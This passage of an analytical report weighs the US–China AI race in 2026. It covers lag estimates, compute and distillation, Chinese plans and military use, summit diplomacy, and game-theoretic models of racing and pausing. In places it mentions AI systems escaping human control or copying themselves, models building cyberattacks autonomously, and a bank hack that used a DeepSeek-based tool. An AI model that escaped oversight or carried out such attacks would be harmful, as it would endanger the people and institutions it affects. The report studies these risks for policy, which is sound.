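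By September K3 had fallen to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, had estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. His estimate seems more sensible than declaring a tie based on a ranking that lasted a few weeks.

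The next surprise was in cybersecurity. In August the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights (the files needed to run it) for two weeks of security work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic found that the model could build complete software attacks without human help, an ability they had first seen five months earlier in their own Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity.

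Five months is not much less than six. The committees' stronger point is that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, unlike CAISI, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it does not confirm the five-month figure.

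Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is 28 per cent behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a recent version of Artificial Analysis' main index, but 8 per cent behind on an early one. In November it scored 47 on the recent version, against 65 for Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses the early version and keeps it fixed so that he can compare models from different years. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives his scores as 337 for K3.1 Pro and 368 for Fable 5.2.

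Raschka found that K3.1 Pro, on the day of its release, matched an American model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. A fixed test is the right way to follow a trend, but labs are more likely to have trained for an older test.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Estimate by | What it covers | Months behind |
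|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | DeepSeek | General ability | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Raschka | Fixed index | About 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Mowshowitz | General ability | At least 4, probably 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Fasano and colleagues | Building cyber attacks | About 5 |
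| GLM-5.3 | August | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | General ability | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Raschka | Fixed index | About 2 |

These figures don't clearly show the gap in general ability closing. The estimates differ more between methods than they changed over the year, and the middle of the range is close to Epoch's seven-month average since 2023. The evidence of narrowing is better for hacking, because UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Premise 2, that the balance is moving the rival's way, therefore has some support for hacking and little for AI as a whole.

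All these estimates date models by their release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months. The article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, since Chinese labs tend to release models quickly. The two months are the writer's own estimate, and unreleased models are hard for outsiders to date.

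### What a seven-month lag means

Software engineering is the ability with the best-known growth rate. Researchers measure it by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the jobs that the model completes in about half of its attempts. The blogger scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model L months behind has a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4), which is about 3.4 for seven months and 1.7 for three. If the best American model can do jobs that take a person 24 hours, a model seven months behind can do jobs of about 7 hours, and one three months behind about 14 hours.

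The factor grows if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of two months, the same seven-month lag would correspond to a factor of 11. The difference in ability can therefore widen while the lag stays at seven months, which is what Mowshowitz meant by "the months are denser now".

The four-month figure applies only to software work and may not hold for other tasks, such as planning a military operation. A model with 3.4 times the time horizon is also not 3.4 times as useful, because a good engineer with the weaker model might split a 24-hour job into four parts and get much the same result.

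### Sixteen times the compute

America's lead in computing power is far larger than its lead in models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

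Export controls are only part of the reason China has fewer AI chips than the United States. 80,000 Hours points out in *China's AI runs on American chips* that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They therefore could not afford as many chips as American companies do, even if Washington let them buy freely. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps little while advanced chips and memory are scarce.

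Chinese labs make up some of the shortfall with smuggled and rented chips. Renting used to be the easier way round the controls, because a data centre in another Asian country could legally buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips, while data centres in the region have spare capacity. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its rented chips.

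IFP calculates from past progress that 16 times the compute, or four doublings, should be worth a lead of about 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If rented chips supplied half of Chinese labs' compute (an invented share), losing them all under the rule would halve that compute and eventually put the labs roughly three months further behind.

### How much is copying

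Compute alone should give the United States a 13-month lead, but researchers have measured only about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, which it estimates shortens the lead by about six and a half months.

Distillation happens on a large scale. In September, Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk. The same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it.

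How much distillation helps is less certain. Subtracting six and a half from thirteen gives a figure close to the measured lag, but the second number rests on few experiments. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese labs keep pace, rejects distillation as the major factor. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can also read about methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after the leader did.

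The effect of distillation on the American lead may soon be testable, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation shortens the lead by six months and the defences hold, Chinese models should fall visibly further behind during 2027. The defences may not hold, because a customer who uses a model for programming still sees every edit it makes and every test it runs, and a rival can learn from those. The result will also be hard to interpret, since the chip rule took effect at about the same time.

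The answer also affects how much an American slowdown would delay Chinese labs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. If so, an extra six months of safety tests before each American release would also delay Chinese labs by about six months, and the real lead might hardly change. But this conclusion depends on IFP's estimate, which is the least reliable figure in the debate.

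### Harder to count than missiles

In 1961 satellites largely settled the dispute over the missile gap because both sides agreed on what to count. Launchers were large and took many months to build, and each additional one meant one more missile that could be fired. AI has no such unit, since a model can be ahead at designing websites and far behind at breaking into networks. Its overall ranking then depends on how much weight the tester gives to each skill.

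The closest equivalent in AI to counting missile launchers is counting chips, but a photograph of a data centre does not show which chips are inside or who is renting them. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

A lab that reports its own scores on public benchmarks knows in advance what will be tested, so it can prepare to look more capable than it is, as the Soviet air force did for foreign observers on Aviation Day in 1955. Satellite photographs did not have this weakness. Private tests reduce the problem, but they require everyone else to trust the tester.

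Today's analysts, however, can test Chinese models directly, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not test Soviet missiles. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and ran it on its own servers. China clearly has very capable models, so premise 1 is better supported than it was in the missile gap. The errors are also smaller. Estimates of the lag differ by a factor of about four, while the forecasts of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 were at least 12 times too high. But analysts can run such tests only as long as Chinese labs publish their weights, and the House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

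Better measurement would not settle how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it should be, and none of them had a clear answer.

### From a model to a fielded system

Before soldiers can use an AI model, someone has to connect it to their data and equipment, test it, find enough chips to run it, and train people to work with it. According to a report by the Center for a New American Security, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the best Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but they are not yet widely used for such work because they need too much power and respond too slowly.

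These delays can easily outweigh a lead in models. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind, and that the American armed forces take 12 months to put a new model into service while the Chinese take three. American soldiers then have the best model from 12 months ago, while Chinese soldiers have a better one, equivalent to the best model from ten months ago.

Cost also matters, because an army or a company may need to run thousands of copies of a model at once. Estimates of the lag compare the best models at almost any price. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with an American model of similar ability, V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. However, a country with a sixteenth of the compute can run far fewer copies of any given model. The compute gap may therefore matter more for how much AI each side can field than for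 whose best model is ahead.

Cyber attacks are the exception, because an attacker can download a model and start using it the same day. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack succeeded even though DeepSeek's models were months behind the American frontier by every estimate except Bloomberg's percentages.

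## Chinese plans, spending and military use of AI

In its published plans, the Chinese government mostly sets targets for using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Americans who call for a crash programme, however, usually assume that Beijing wants to be the first to build superintelligence. Tests of Chinese models don't show what the government wants, because they measure only what Chinese labs can build.

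### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan that alarmed Washington. It set targets for three dates, cited here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Technology | Core AI industry, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion |
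| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion |

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted a first-mover advantage for China, and told civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in theory and algorithms and was behind in high-end chips.

According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), China's industry ministry expected the core AI industry to have passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($173 billion) in 2025. That is three times the target for that year and already more than the target for 2030. But Chinese officials decide what counts as "core", and the industry's size doesn't measure how inventive it is.

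The next big plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is mainly about adoption. Officials want the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so new phones can count towards the target whether or not China has the world's best model. The State Council also supports research on AI chips, very large computing clusters and several approaches to building models, but its plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out.

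### Half a sentence on general AI

The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 mentions general AI. The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Chinese sentence, quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has "explore" without "actively".

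Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* says the plan contains the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy reads the plan's use of "explore" as a hedge, perhaps because officials doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI. A participant in the online discussion replies that the Chinese term has been in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose AI". On that reading, officials may only want models with many uses. Chinese speakers use the term for both ideas, so the wording alone doesn't show which one officials meant.

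The rest of the plan is better evidence. Officials promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and a government already running a crash programme would presumably be past that stage. They write much more urgently about chips and other technologies that China has to import, promising "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". An independent supply of chips would help China build AGI, but it would also help with almost everything else Beijing wants from AI.

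### Is China racing to AGI?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long treated AI as a tool, and that its leaders ask what it can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A state project to build AGI by scaling up models would need central control of the country's compute, and the government has made no concerted effort to establish it.

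Other analyses of the plans describe similar priorities. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers are competing along other lines, namely efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, which reflects both Beijing's policy and the limits they face. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds a political motive, since officials want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

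Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest, calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The fiction is dangerous partly because it could come true if Chinese leaders conclude from American talk that they have to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is slightly more cautious, finding that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public", and that Chinese work on AI lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

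The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) sounds more alarmed in its annual threat assessment, which calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". This is consistent with Sheehan, because a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build AGI first, and the assessment's next sentence is about Chinese adoption of AI "at scale". The Intelligence Community also judges that America's lead is driving other powers to build competing AI industries, which is the kind of rival response that has to be counted under premise 5.

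Statements by Chinese company leaders are better evidence for the view that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective, and counts Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

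Chinese company leaders, like American ones, have a reason to exaggerate their ambitions to impress investors. Even so, those ambitions make China's lack of a central AGI programme less reassuring. The American effort to build AGI isn't a central programme either, and Chinese companies could likewise reach AGI on their own while their government focused on using AI in areas such as hospitals. Shortages of chips and money are more likely to hold them back than official indifference.

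The government could also change its policy. In February 2026, at a technology park near Beijing, Xi Jinping praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. Trivium notes that officials included AI agents in the Five-Year Plan even though agents had become popular only months earlier. If Beijing ordered companies to pool the chips they already have, it could probably give one lab far more compute than any Chinese lab has now. It could not get better chips this way, and Trivium expects policymakers will have to wait for Chinese manufacturers to make progress.

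On this evidence, Beijing wants to lead in AI and to stop depending on American technology, but has not committed much to reaching AGI first. That weakens the case for an American Manhattan Project more than the case for competing. Americans who think winning means having the world run on American technology face real competition from China, since Beijing says it is trying to spread AI widely at home and abroad.

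### State money and private money

A crash programme should show up in spending. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a New York Times report, cites an estimate that state-guided Chinese investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private AI funding in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025 alone, about one and a half times the Chinese funds' total for those 24 years.

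The two figures cover different years and different kinds of money. The Chinese total excludes private investment, and much of it predates today's models. It also excludes 2025, when the Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more. If all that money reached AI companies within a few years, state support would be many times its earlier average of about $8 billion a year. But the pledges may not all be spent, and a state bank's loan to a robot factory would do little to help train a frontier model.

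The gap between individual companies is easier to see. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its share listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Company announcements also allow a rough comparison of spending on data centres. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The same month, Amazon told investors to expect about $100 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI.

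Chinese spending also buys less computing than the totals suggest. Provinces built data centres that stood partly idle, and authorities have had to sell the spare capacity. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach to technology but warned provincial governments against reckless spending. The warning suggests that he does not expect the contest to be over in two years.

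Beijing's treatment of American chips also suggests that it is not rushing to build AGI. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. But according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, no chips had been delivered because Beijing was quietly steering its companies towards Chinese suppliers. A government in a hurry would probably have taken the chips. Beijing seems to have put strengthening its chip industry ahead of getting better models sooner, which makes sense if it expects a long contest.

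### What the army has in service

An American programme should respond to what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has fielded or soon will, so a Chinese plan alone cannot make the military case for racing. Janes, a publisher of defence information, reports that China's new Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for warfare built around AI. The plan emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. This is good evidence of the PLA's aims, but it does not show how many of these capabilities the PLA already has.

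Public displays are not much better evidence. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. The technology park that Xi visited exhibits chips designed for nuclear missiles. Spectators at either can't tell how much of the equipment works or how much it does without a human operator.

An article in The Cipher Brief asserts that Beijing is deploying autonomous drones "at speed", but does not identify any drone or unit or give a number. Its most specific example is a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise military healthcare. Better healthcare helps an army, but it is not the military use of AI that Americans fear. The article also claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", although it explains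 earlier that armed forces take years to absorb AI.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that China has any advantage in linking military and civilian industry. In ChinAI, he describes his forthcoming study of how well countries share technologies, facilities and staff between the two sectors. He finds that China is well behind the United States, despite years of official campaigns to join the sectors.

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids and notices of contracts awarded, which give a more detailed picture. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was twice the Pentagon's AI request for 2021, though the two totals do not cover the same things. In a 2025 study of almost 3,000 award notices from 2023 and 2024, the centre's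 researchers found many private companies and civilian universities among the winners, alongside the state-owned arms makers.

These records show what the PLA wants, who supplies it and sometimes the price, but not whether a system works or whether any unit uses it. A tender may attract no acceptable bid, and a supplier may deliver a prototype that is never used. The sample is also skewed, because the PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases secret and suppliers have an incentive to describe ordinary software as "intelligent". Later contracts for spare parts, repairs and operator training would be stronger evidence of use, since armies seldom buy those for equipment they don't use.

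Chinese AI is most likely to matter soon in cyber operations. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, so China already has the units and would only need to give them better tools. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might also give the state early access to flaws that AI models discover. Ding grants that Anthropic has a point here, but cites a study that found it unclear who must report and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting.

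### What three summits produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. He said the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead.

Trump and Xi made more definite commitments in Washington in September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they agreed to create a channel for handling incidents involving AI, hold a separate dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Trump explained that he dislikes the word "artificial" because it sounds fake,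 so the new term is not evidence of Chinese goals. He also ruled out slowing down and put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than nearly all published estimates.

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese account was less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for more co-ordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control.

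The new American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main remaining disputes. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar who thinks Beijing's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

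The two governments have announced no limits on what either may build. The incident channel could still be useful, because a runaway AI agent might look like an attack, and each side would want to ask the other before retaliating. But the talks are poor evidence about whether China is racing, since a government might want them because it feared AI or because it was behind and hoped to delay tighter chip controls.

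### Reading intentions from public documents

Chinese officials increasingly describe very powerful AI as dangerous. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a 2025 framework in which China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

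Such warnings could lead to restraint or to a race, because a leader who believes in an intelligence explosion has good reason to fear both losing control of it and a rival reaching one first. So far Beijing has not slowed down. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also listed threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers of AI.

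Outsiders learned what Soviet planners had wanted only after the Cold War, from private papers and interviews, and they still disagree about it. Soviet public statements had been unreliable, since Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have and his successors falsely denied having a biological weapons programme. China's published plans are more reliable than boasts, because thousands of local officials have to act on them. Their emphasis on adopting AI is therefore probably sincere. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to disclose a secret AGI project in a Five-Year Plan, so the absence of one from the published plans is only weak evidence that none exists.

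Secrecy about work that used to be public can be more revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Leading Chinese labs still publish technical papers and release many of their best models for anyone to download. If they stopped and chips from several companies began to move to one site, American analysts would have much better grounds to conclude that China was racing for AGI. A halt to publication alone would be ambiguous, because a company might only want to protect its products, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

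## Models, exercises and analogies for an AI race

No country has built superintelligence, so nobody can check claims about a race for it against what happened, as historians can for the missile gap. The evidence on how such a race would go comes from mathematical models, role-playing exercises and comparisons with nuclear weapons. This evidence can show which assumptions make racing worthwhile, but most of its numbers are guesses.

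Unlike races in battleships and missiles, a race for superintelligence would also risk loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. If a country hurries a missile into service and the missile fails, that country suffers most, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm everyone, including a rival that had been careful. An arms-race argument for AI has to include this risk under premise 5.

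### How much risk is winning worth?

Suppose a government values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at r, and a catastrophe at 0. If it does not race, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and if there is no catastrophe it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Racing raises that chance to 80 per cent but also raises the risk of catastrophe to q. The two choices are then worth:

not racing: 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4r)

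racing: (1 − q) × (0.8 + 0.2r)

If r is 0.5, not racing is worth 0.76 and racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − q), so racing is better only if q is below about 16 per cent. If r is 0, so that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is about 29 per cent.

This example assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the government does. The table shows how the limit moves when that and other assumptions change.

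| Case | Chance of winning without racing | Chance of winning with racing | Risk without racing | Limit if r = 0.5 | Limit if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 60% | 80% | 5% | 16% | 29% |
| Racing helps less | 60% | 65% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| The rival responds by racing too | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The rival is racing already | 40% | 60% | 15% | 26% | 43% |

If racing only provokes the rival to race, the government gains nothing by it and should not accept any extra risk. If the rival is already racing, the government faces a 15 per cent risk whatever it does and will probably lose if it holds back, so it can justify taking much bigger risks. The case for an American crash programme therefore depends heavily on whether China is already running one, and the evidence for that is still weak.

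### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) lets each team choose how careful to be, whereas racing carries a fixed risk in the example. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams.

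The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2, so that capability can matter more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and so do more teams in most cases. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities do best by taking every precaution. If they know everything about them, the leader can see how close the other team is, and it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the other team to overtake it by being more reckless. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety level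 is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

This seems to be an argument against publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models, though the teams in this model can't make agreements, and real governments would need information about each other to keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. They also found that when capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

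Some evidence suggests that companies cut corners under pressure. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, collected examples in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

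### When holding back can last

People often defend racing by saying that if America does not build superintelligence, China will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when that structure applies. In their model, written at RAND, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The first country gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but a country that stays at the normal pace against an accelerating rival has only a chance x, which is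 below one half. Accelerating is the best reply to a cautious rival if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 6 each, though both would get 7 by holding back. If c is 2, a country does worse by accelerating against a cautious rival, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint can last if each side trusts the other.

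In this model, a country never holds back while its rival accelerates, however large c is. It incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, so it may as well try to be first. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, and Abraham and colleagues note that the results could change without that assumption.

In a longer version of the model, countries also earn money from AI while they wait for AGI. A long wait then makes restraint easier if cautious development earns more in the meantime, and harder if fast development does. The second case seems more likely, because companies that move fast have been attracting customers and investors.

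Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race already under way, in which each country decides when to deploy its AGI and the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of each country's decision. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow either country down, and Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would either. He suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize.

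The terms cancel only if a country faces the same risk whether it deploys or waits. If its own haste adds to the danger, they no longer cancel, and there is again a limit beyond which racing is not worthwhile. In the worked example's fourth case, that limit is 26 or 43 per cent, which is frighteningly high.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give countries a choice between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. They find four possible situations:

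- Both countries pause because they fear a catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both race, which is likeliest when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

A smaller prize for winning and more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain. That doubt has probably shrunk as AI has improved, which in this model makes a pause harder to sustain.

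The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those are opinions, and most date from 2023. The assumption that a pause carries no risk also favours pausing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But Roussel and colleagues do not claim that a pause is always rational, and their fourth situation is awkward for supporters of a pause.

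### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some advocates of racing say they want to win for the sake of safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote Aschenbrenner's version of this argument, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to get safety right, and could then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength. Amodei's rule for slowing down relies on the same idea.

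The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader that knows it is further ahead takes more precautions. But each team's capability in the model is fixed from the start, so no team has to race to get a lead. A real crash programme might also bring the dangerous period closer. Suppose, with invented figures, that it lengthens the American lead from seven months to 12 but makes superintelligence arrive a year sooner. Safety researchers would gain five months at the end but lose 12 months before that. This could still be worthwhile if a month's work on a nearly finished system, with that system's help, achieves more than several months of earlier work. Advocates of a crash programme need to show that it does, because a longer lead alone does not prove it.

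In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then China has a strong reason to stop an American project, by force if necessary. They argue that a race would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and undermine liberal democracy, since the people in charge of such a system could use it at home. They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint.

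This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the winner takes everything. It is less effective against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, though that person also has less reason to run a crash programme. Even if both countries would prefer restraint, each still has to believe the other is holding back.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which they summarise in later work with Rendall, makes further objections. It argues that a race takes time and resources away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes similar reasoning by the philosopher Toby Ord about Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would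 stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work at the end.

A lead is supposed to allow the leader to slow down, so the leader also has to be willing to do so. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. That is slightly unfair after the September accord on internal controls and audits, but Trump has ruled out slowing down.

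### Would the winner dominate?

How bad it would be to come second (r in the worked example) depends largely on whether the winner could dominate everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he argues that even a country with superintelligence could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against the United States.

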